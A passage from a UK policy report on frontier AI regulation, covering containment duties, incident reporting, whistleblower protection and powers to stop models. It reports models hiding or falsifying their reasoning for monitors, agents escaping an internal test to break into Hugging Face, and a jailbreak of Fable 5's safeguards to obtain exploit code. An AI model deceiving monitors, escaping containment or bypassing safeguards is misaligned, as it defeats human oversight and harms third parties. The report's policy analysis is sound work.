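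### What employees told Axios

Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders believed the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

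OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That does not address the concern about models already in use inside the company. Anthropic responded more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

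The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority at companies of this size. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But in the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed the substance of the story, and Anthropic's reply supports the committee's view that controls need to begin before release.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, believes the risk from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and says the company does not yet have a plan to align such a system. If he is right, Parliament has some time to build an inspectorate, but it would be unwise to wait until the dangerous models exist.

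### What a Bill could require before release

British law already regulates genetic modification research before there is a product to sell. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory modifying microbes must assess the risk, place the work in one of four classes and use matching containment. It must notify the Health and Safety Executive before it first uses a site for this work. It needs consent only for the two most dangerous classes, so routine experiments can go ahead with little delay.

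An AI Bill could also start with a notice. Before a training run likely to pass the law's computing threshold, the developer would tell the regulator the expected scale, the location and the name of a responsible manager. It would give a second notice when staff start using the model for real work. The Bill would have to define that moment, because researchers routinely try out unfinished models. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the similar problem of distinguishing routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. The duty to give the second notice could begin when the model has permission to change the company's own systems, or work on a successor, without a person approving each step. It is much easier for an inspector to check permissions than to judge whether research has become "recursive".

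Developers would then assess risks at set points. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for tests each time effective computing power grew fourfold during training, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. If the fourfold rule counted only raw operations, a run first assessed at 10²⁵ operations would be assessed again at 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶. The three-month rule matters more now that developers gain so much from later training and better tools. The Bill should also require an assessment before a developer gives a model wider permissions.

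To protect the weights, the regulator could require a level of security based on who is likely to try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes five levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. Some safeguards are easy to check, such as a limit on outgoing traffic from the company's secure network. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. With a limit of one megabyte a second, copying them out takes more than 11 days, which gives staff a chance to notice. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can make security a condition of starting to train.

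The regulator would also need a right of inspection. Health and safety inspectors can already enter a workplace, examine records and require people to answer questions. Burnham wants the independent experts who check on developers to be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to Byrne's transcript. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and rotates them so that they do not grow too close to the operator.

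California's SB 53 and the EU's rules already partly cover training and internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

| Possible requirement | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | None | Developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
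| Notice of internal use | No notice at the start, but regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months | No separate notice |
| Risk assessment at set points | Developer's framework must cover reviews before it uses a model extensively in-house | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses during development, then a full assessment before sale |
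| Security for weights | Developer publishes and follows its own practices, including for unreleased models | Protection against outside thieves, insiders and models that copy themselves |
| Tested containment | Framework must address models that evade oversight, with no required test | Security testing, with no common standard for containment |
| Right of inspection | None | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |

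Britain cannot copy a complete text from either California's law or the EU's AI Act. California's law deals with internal use more directly, but the state judges each developer against a framework the developer wrote. The EU has stronger investigative powers, but its Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A developer that never planned to sell a model in Europe could therefore avoid the Act's duties altogether.

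ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the UK to go further and license frontier developers before, during and after development. It also wants to prohibit dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. A licence would give the regulator more control than a notice, but officials would have to decide in advance which research to allow, using today's weak forecasts and tests.

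### Showing that containment works

In September, Onwurah asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what it had discussed with developers about preventing AI systems from bypassing containment. A statutory duty could require developers to prevent a model from reaching systems outside its authorised environment, copying its own weights or giving itself new permissions. Developers would choose the methods and have to demonstrate that they work. A list of required methods in the Act would soon go out of date, and attackers could learn from it what to expect.

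As part of a demonstration, the developer should have to show how quickly its staff detect an escape and shut the model down, because a series of failed escapes is not enough. Suppose testers instruct a model to break out 300 times and it fails every time. If the attempts were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 would succeed. But if the company runs 10,000 sessions a day and the model tries to escape in one of every 1,000, it makes ten attempts a day. At a success rate just under one in 100, it would get out about once every ten days.

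Independent testers should repeat the exercise whenever the developer introduces a more capable model or changes the environment. They would also need to examine the ordinary equipment around that environment. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a licensed research site at Pirbright in Surrey and infected nearby farms. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains, which two organisations on the site had disagreed about maintaining. A Bill should make one named company responsible for containment, even if it rents its computers from another.

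### Research, secrecy and the UK's small share of training

Researchers will object that officials should not intervene in a laboratory that has harmed nobody. Some safety research also depends on deliberately training a badly behaved model, so a rule against dangerous models could stop work that makes other models safer. A compromise based on the rules for modified microbes would require only a record for small experiments and let developers build a dangerous model if they have suitable containment. The burden would be modest for a company that already carries out these assessments, but much greater if every notice turned into a request for permission. Ministers should resist that for routine work. Whether the regulator could order a pause is a separate decision.

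Keeping information secret is a more serious problem. Competitors would learn a good deal about a company's plans from a notice of a large training run, and spies would want to read the regulator's files. The government has also had trouble protecting its own systems. In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The regulator should therefore keep as little information as possible. Inspectors could read training records and test results on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

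Britain's small share of frontier training limits what the law can achieve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its worldwide sample, China 15%, and all other countries together 10%. A developer could also use a data centre abroad to avoid a duty that applied only to activity in Britain.

Internal use is different because researchers in London can work with a model that runs in Texas. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London. The Bill could cover companies whose staff in Britain use an unreleased frontier model, as well as companies that sell frontier models to British customers. British inspectors could then visit the London offices, but they would need the company's agreement to enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

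Even without such a visit, the UK could ask for the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send to California. Copying them to a British regulator would cost almost nothing. But each summary covers only what the developer chose to assess, so the regulator would still need the power to ask further questions. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) is right that Britain needs support from the United States and China for stronger controls on training itself.

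## Reporting incidents and protecting staff who speak up

A regulator needs either a law that obliges developers to report accidents or staff who can disclose them, since a developer's own risk summaries will not reveal an accident the company would rather keep quiet. The committee thinks Britain does not provide properly for either, and lists incident reporting as its sixth gap and whistleblower protection as its tenth. The two support each other, because managers are more likely to report an incident promptly if they know their staff could lawfully report it instead.

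*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 ways of reducing the risks of general-purpose models. Safety incident reports, combined with the sharing of security information, were among the three measures they favoured most, with more than 60% agreement in each of four areas of risk. This is only expert opinion, because no compulsory reporting scheme for frontier AI had yet run long enough for its results to be judged.

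### What companies must report now

No UK law requires a developer to report that its model has escaped from a test or attacked somebody's computers. Onwurah asked the government, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, which reporting rules applied to the break-in at Hugging Face and whether ministers thought them adequate.

Existing reporting duties cover some of the damage an incident might do. An organisation that loses personal data must normally tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 set the same limit for reporting serious disruption to certain services. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* lists who must comply: operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, and online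 marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing providers.

If an AI agent wiped a hospital's appointment system, the hospital might therefore have to report the disruption, but the agent's developer would not. This would be true even if ten other customers had complained of the same fault and only the developer could see the pattern.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the NIS Regulations. Ministers introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will take the Bill up again on 7 December, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports. At this stage the two Houses normally deal only with points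 they still disagree on, so there is little room to add a new scheme for AI developers.

The Bill would extend the rules to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. These organisations would have to send a short notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would go to the relevant regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. Organisations would also have to report a significant security breach even if their service kept running. This is an improvement because an intruder preparing an attack may avoid disrupting anything.

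But the Bill may not reach a developer whose model misbehaves. When it introduced the Bill, the government acknowledged in a statement to Parliament that the regime covers only services so essential that their disruption would affect daily life. Testing an unreleased model is not such a service. Under the Bill as introduced, incidents are also judged by their effect in the UK, and the July break-in involved two US-based companies.

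Some members of both Houses have tried to bring AI into the Bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records an amendment that Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved in February. It would have required organisations, when deciding whether an incident was serious enough to report, to consider whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to their sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm. That would have given more weight to near misses, but only at organisations the Bill already covered.

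Peers asked for the Bill to cover AI vendors themselves, but the government refused, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Cyber Bill Excludes AI Vendors Amid Rising Concerns*. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, argued that regulating vendors would not stop hostile actors from misusing AI. Her argument does not apply to the July case, in which the agents acted without any hostile user.

In October ministers became more open to the idea. In a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could help people identify and report near misses, and understand the risk of losing control of AI. A week later ministers tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* explains that the amendment is meant to help the government find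 out how these incidents happen and stop them recurring. Ministers will set out the detail later in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act), after consulting industry.

Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that this amendment goes much further. On Smith's reading, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier under the Bill, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. Smith fears this will delay British access to new models. Even on this reading, the power would depend on a link to an essential service, and a developer could not know what it had to report until ministers had written the regulations. The proposed AI Bill would still need its own reporting duty.

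### What should count as an incident

In its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, The Future Society (2026) found that definitions of AI incidents are unclear and inconsistent. A definition that depends on harm is the easiest to apply, but it excludes the most useful warnings.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk. It must also report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. When nobody has been hurt, the developer has to report an incident only if the model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company whose model escapes and breaks into another company without injuring anyone can therefore conclude that it has nothing to report.

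British workplace law is a better starting point. Under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, employers must report certain "dangerous occurrences" even when nobody is hurt, such as the collapse of a crane or the accidental release of a dangerous germ. An AI Bill could contain a similar list, which might include a model gaining access to computers outside its authorised environment, copying its own weights or disabling its monitoring, and the theft of a model's weights. Ministers could update the list by regulations.

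The list would need an exception for research, because safety researchers deliberately provoke models into deception to learn how to prevent it. California excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it. In Britain, the exception should end as soon as a model escapes the test environment or affects anyone outside the experiment. Otherwise it would cover an escape like the one in July.

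The definition could also be so wide that it covers every mistake. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 involves a trivial step outside the agent's instructions, the company would have to send 36,500 reports a year. A better rule would require companies to report the listed events promptly and log the rest, submitting totals every three months and giving inspectors access to the full log. A sudden rise in the totals could show that a new model was behaving worse than the last one.

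### Who should hear, how fast, and what the public should see

The Bill could give companies one place to report incidents, staffed day and night, so that a company in an emergency does not have to work out which of several authorities to call. It could also require the regulator to pass reports on to AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI should have the same duty to report as the companies, because models also acted against real people during its own tests.

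Separate deadlines for reporting an incident and explaining its cause work better than a single deadline. On the first day, staff may know only that an agent has escaped and that they have not yet stopped it, but outside help is most useful then. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must follow up with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause.

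The time limit for reporting should start when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. If it starts only once the company is certain, a slow internal investigation postpones the deadline. Companies also need to look for incidents. The Future Society found that organisations often detect them too late. Under the EU code, companies must monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report problems.

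The victims need to know as well. The Cyber Bill would make some providers warn customers whom an incident has probably harmed. A developer's duty would have to go further, because an agent can attack an organisation that isn't the developer's customer. People may also mistake a genuine warning for a fraud. In a survey of 1,000 British adults cited by Business Quarter, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was real. The regulator could list current warnings on its website so that recipients could check them.

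Publishing every report immediately could show other attackers how to repeat an incident. California exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. But anonymising the summary does little to hide which company was involved when only a handful train frontier models. It would be more useful for a British regulator to publish a technical account of each serious incident once the company has fixed the weakness, so that other developers can check their own systems.

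Foreign authorities may need the reports too. Telecompaper notes that the government wants to restrict international sharing under the Cyber Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A similar limit in an AI Bill would let British officials share a report with the United States, where most of the companies are, but not with China.

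### The July break-in under four sets of rules

To compare the deadlines, suppose OpenAI's staff discovered the break-in at Hugging Face at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 July 2026, and all four sets of rules were already in force.

| Rules | First report due | Would they have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Bill | Short notice by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 14 July, fuller report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 16 July | Not for OpenAI, unless a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier |
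| New York, RAISE Act (72 hours) | 9 a.m. on Thursday 16 July | Probably not, because the definition closely follows California's |
| EU code of practice (5 days for a serious cyber security breach) | Saturday 18 July | Probably, if the EU's rules applied to the model |
| California, SB 53 (15 days) | Tuesday 28 July | No |

The EU code gives a company two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code, but the agents escaped during an internal test, and the AI Act exempts research on a model before it reaches the market. If the model was not yet on sale in Europe, OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the escape to the Commission. California sets a 24-hour deadline, but only for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

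Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion under the UK Bill, even though OpenAI did not have to. It hosts other people's models and data, so it could count as a cloud provider, which would have to report any significant effect in Britain. The authorities would then have heard about the intrusion from the victim, which could not have explained how the agents got out of OpenAI's test.

Only California's rules were in force and enforceable in July. If a British Bill copied the shortest deadline but used California's definition of an incident, it would require very fast reporting of events that hardly ever happen.

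### How a reporting scheme can fail

Companies may report too much. When the 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches began in May 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of the calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. The calls did little harm because a short conversation settled them. A Bill could provide for similar informal advice.

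Underreporting is hard to notice because the authority never sees the missing reports. An MP told regulators at a hearing on the Cyber Bill that some people in the industry had complained of low levels of reporting and enforcement under the current NIS Regulations (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*). Companies have good reasons to stay quiet, since a report can bring bad publicity and lawsuits, while the largest fine for a breach of California's law is $1 million. If the state discovered one concealed incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding one would be at most $100,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the expected fine would rise fivefold but still be small.

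The Future Society also describes how hard it is to give companies an incentive to disclose incidents. A law could count a prompt report in a company's favour when setting a penalty, and make deliberate concealment a separate and more serious breach. Aviation authorities have long encouraged pilots to report honest mistakes by leaving most of them unpunished.

A report is also useless if nobody acts on it. British banks and other businesses send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up individually. Frontier developers would send far fewer, but each one might take a specialist days of work. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that peers on the National Resilience Committee have already urged ministers to give cyber regulators enough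 resources to enforce their rules. An AI Bill could require the regulator to assess every urgent report within a day and to publish how often it manages this.

### What British law offers a whistleblower

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They cover employees, agency staff and many contractors from their first day at work. An employer may not sack them or treat them badly for making a protected disclosure, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation for a dismissal. The protections generally do not cover volunteers or people who are genuinely self-employed. They also do not stop a developer from cutting off an outside evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

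To qualify, workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a failing on a statutory list. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, environmental damage and danger to anyone's health or safety. Workers can meet this test even if they turn out to be wrong.

The reference to health or safety covers a dangerous but lawful model only if the danger has already arisen or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a different item on the list, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. An engineer who sees a 2% chance that a model will kill a thousand people expects twenty deaths on average, but does not think that any death is likely. A later tribunal might be more generous, but an engineer deciding whether to speak cannot count on that. Workers must also disclose facts,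 not just a general opinion that the company is reckless.

The rest of the proposed Bill would solve part of this problem. If developers had a legal duty to contain their models and report escapes, an employee who revealed a breach would be disclosing a failure to meet a legal obligation. For dangers that no specific duty covers, Parliament could add to the list a reasonable belief that a frontier model poses a serious risk to the public, whether or not harm is likely.

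Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. A worker qualifies most easily by telling the employer. A worker can also tell a "prescribed person", an outside body that ministers have named to receive disclosures on particular subjects, but must then reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. The conditions for telling a journalist are stricter. For example, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances.

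The Financial Conduct Authority is the prescribed person for much misconduct in banking, and the Information Commissioner for misuse of personal data. No one has that role for frontier AI safety, and AISI is not on the list of prescribed persons. The Health and Safety Executive can receive disclosures about work that endangers the public, which might include a dangerous model, but it has no special expertise in AI. Ministers can add a body to the list by order, so they could add AISI without waiting for the Bill.

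AISI's staff have less protection. The Employment Rights Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and civil servants can commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 by revealing certain information about security or defence. If officials ignored an AISI tester's warning about a model, the tester would need a secure and lawful way to take it further, perhaps to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

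### Contracts and pressure at AI companies

In Britain, a company cannot enforce a confidentiality clause against a protected disclosure, but it can still enforce one against a warning that falls outside the statutory list. Contracts therefore matter most for warnings about dangers that break no law, which the list covers least well.

The clearest evidence of restrictive contracts comes from OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and could lose shares they had already earned if they did not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified to the committee, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI then released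 former staff from the promise.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from speaking to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected their right to do so and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. That same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

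These contracts are now more than two years old, and the companies say they have changed them, but employees can still face pressure without a written ban. Kokotajlo told MPs in October that he had felt pushed to soften his public statements, and the insiders who described dangerous models to Axios in November did so anonymously. An employee who hopes to stay in a small industry has reason to be careful even if their contract permits criticism.

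In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former staff of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff anonymously warn directors, regulators and independent experts, and to accept public criticism when those channels failed. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline.

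Companies can fairly object that a broad right to speak would let staff give away trade secrets. Protecting confidential reports to a regulator would address most of that concern, because the regulator could investigate without publishing anything. The law could keep its stricter conditions for staff who go to the press.

### California's protections and staff abroad

SB 53 protects employees who warn of a danger even when the developer has broken no law. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This test avoids the British problem with the word "likely", although the risk must meet California's definition of catastrophic. The law bans contracts that prevent these disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send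 monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors at least quarterly.

But California's law covers a narrower group of staff than Britain's. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who discovered that the company had hidden an escape would have to rely on other laws. A British Bill could adopt California's test of danger and its internal reporting channel, and apply them to everyone the Employment Rights Act already covers.

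Most people who work on frontier models are outside Britain, and the Employment Rights Act usually protects only those whose jobs have a strong connection with Britain. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London qualifies, but an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco almost certainly does not. SB 53 would not protect the engineer for warning the British government either, because it covers only disclosures to California's attorney general, US federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

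The Bill could forbid any developer that sells to British customers from punishing someone for giving information to the UK regulator, wherever that person works. The regulator could fine the company, but it could not get an engineer in California reinstated. The engineer might also face a trade secrets lawsuit, because whistleblower immunity under US federal trade secrets law covers reports to American officials but not British ones. Until the two governments agree on better protection, the engineer would be safest reporting to an American authority that could pass the warning to the UK regulator.

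## Stopping a model and handling releases that cannot be undone

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if AISI found a serious risk that it would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that sectoral laws give powers to act against serious risks. He cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep a risky supplier out of public contracts, and legislation on dangerous chemical and biological incidents. Neither would stop a company from selling the model to other customers.

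Since 2023, the UK government has asked frontier developers to be prepared to pause development or deployment if promised safeguards are not in place, but a company that does not pause breaks no law. The committee lists the lack of a power to stop a model as the seventh gap. The eighth concerns releases that cannot be reversed, mostly those of open-weight models.

### A regulator separate from AISI

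The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and withdraw a service already on sale. Pausing training is the least disruptive, because developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the last one. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour to rent, a two-week pause wastes about $67 million, or less if the company uses the chips for something else. A delayed release may cost more because rivals can launch first. Withdrawing a service also hurts customers who depend on it.

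However, an order to pause training does little unless it also covers internal use of the unfinished model and the security of its weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for an American project to build human-level AI, recommends checkpoints at which developers must present a safety case before they continue. It also recommends letting both leaders and technical staff trigger an emergency pause.

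The best reason to separate testing from enforcement, given by the Tony Blair Institute, is that developers are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. A tester with the power to ban a model might also favour tests that are easy to defend in court over more informative ones. When the government set up AISI, it said AISI would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. British aviation has a similar division. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes to prevent more of them, not to assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules.

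But if the regulator relies on AISI's results, companies will know that whatever they show AISI could be used against them. The Bill could reduce this problem by requiring AISI to tell the regulator when it believes a model meets the legal test for a stop order, and by letting it keep routine discussions confidential.

A shortage of staff is a bigger obstacle. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Hiring that many specialists from AISI for a British regulator could take up to a third of the institute's technical experts. A smaller regulator that left the testing to AISI would be more practical, but it would still need lawyers, inspectors and enough specialists to challenge AISI's advice.

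Some politicians oppose any new body. In a Lords debate in June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper argued that existing regulators should apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. That could work for hospitals and banks that use AI. But no existing regulator decides whether a frontier model is safe to train or release, so Parliament would still have to give one of them new powers and staff.

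The regulator would also need some independence from the business department, which promotes AI. The Department of Energy used to both encourage North Sea oil production and oversee safety on the platforms. After Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States used export control law to stop a frontier model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) reports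 that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If so, the order did almost nothing to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it says the US government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

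Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address officials' concern about access by foreign nationals. The filter applies equally to Americans and foreigners, so it seems poorly suited to that concern.

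Keir Starmer's government had spent the weekend after the order asking for a British exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about twenty trusted partners at the US government's request. The public got access on 9 July. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) counts the delay as twelve days.

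Accounts of the damage differ. SC Magazine UK describes widespread disruption and cites a lawsuit by Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada lost access. The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled. Key thought the disruption was minimal because Fable had been available for only a few days. Key's account is more convincing for most British users, since Anthropic's other models kept working and few hospitals could have rebuilt an essential service around a new product in three days. A similar order a year after launch could do much more harm.

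The episode did more lasting damage to Britain's confidence in its access to American models. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* points out that customers in Britain had nowhere in the country to appeal. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the restrictions as evidence that Britain could not count on its allies for access to technology. Its chair, Onwurah, warned that access could be "cut off at the whim of its partners" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). Any British power to stop a model would expose the same customers to a second government's decisions, although they could at least challenge those decisions in Britain.

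*The Fable Fiasco*, by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, criticises the US government for acting on a third party's claim without notice or published criteria. Anthropic also objected, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated its support for a power to block unsafe deployments, exercised through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

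### Designing a stop power

The Bill would first have to define what justifies an order. A sensible starting point is how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator could use the same criteria but should not leave the scoring to the companies it regulates.

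Comparing each model only with the last could miss a large cumulative increase in danger. If ten successive models each made an attacker 10% more effective, no single increase would look large, but together they would make the attacker about 2.6 times as effective. The regulator should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline. It would need separate grounds for acting when a model behaves dangerously without any user asking it to, and when a developer refuses to provide access or evidence, since refusal is much easier to prove than danger.

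The standard of proof should depend on how much the order would cost. Suppose a three-week suspension costs customers and the developer £50 million and could prevent a disaster costing £5 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. If the regulator had to show that disaster was more likely than not, it would have to allow almost all such risks. A permanent ban costs much more, so it needs stronger evidence. The Bill could allow a short order on reasonable suspicion of a serious risk and require fuller proof to extend it.

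Future of Life Institute's *FLI Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), written for American legislators, would require the developer to prove that an advanced system is suitable for release and would let independent auditors prohibit its release. This is reasonable before launch, when the developer has most of the evidence and few customers depend on the product. Once a service is in wide use, the case for making the regulator justify withdrawal is stronger, because withdrawal would also harm people outside the company.

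The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already has a similar power. Its inspectors can issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity, such as running a fairground ride, if they believe it involves a risk of serious personal injury. They do not have to wait for an accident, and the notice can take effect immediately. The operator has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force in the meantime.

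In 2013 inspectors found corroded stairways and walkways on a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea and issued such a notice to ban their use. Chevron appealed, and after the ban it had the metal tested, which showed that people were not in danger of falling through. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the tribunal could use those results to cancel the notice, even though the inspectors did not have them when they acted. An AI regulator could likewise act quickly on limited evidence if the developer had a prompt chance to show that the danger was not real. In the Fable case, Anthropic could have presented its tests of weaker models to a tribunal.

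Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the AI Act does not require developers to get approval before a launch. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported (Gao Ya, 2026). The power to restrict or withdraw models therefore depends on a duty to report incidents, because a regulator cannot act on an incident it doesn't know about.

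A third kind of power under the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to cut a website off from British users or from the businesses that support it.

| Feature | EU AI Office | HSE | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | A dangerous activity covered by health and safety law | British access to an online service, or business support for it |
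| Main test | The measure is necessary and appropriate | An inspector believes there is a risk of serious personal injury | The service keeps breaching its duties, or probably is in breach and the risk is too urgent to wait |
| Who decides | European Commission | Inspector | Court |
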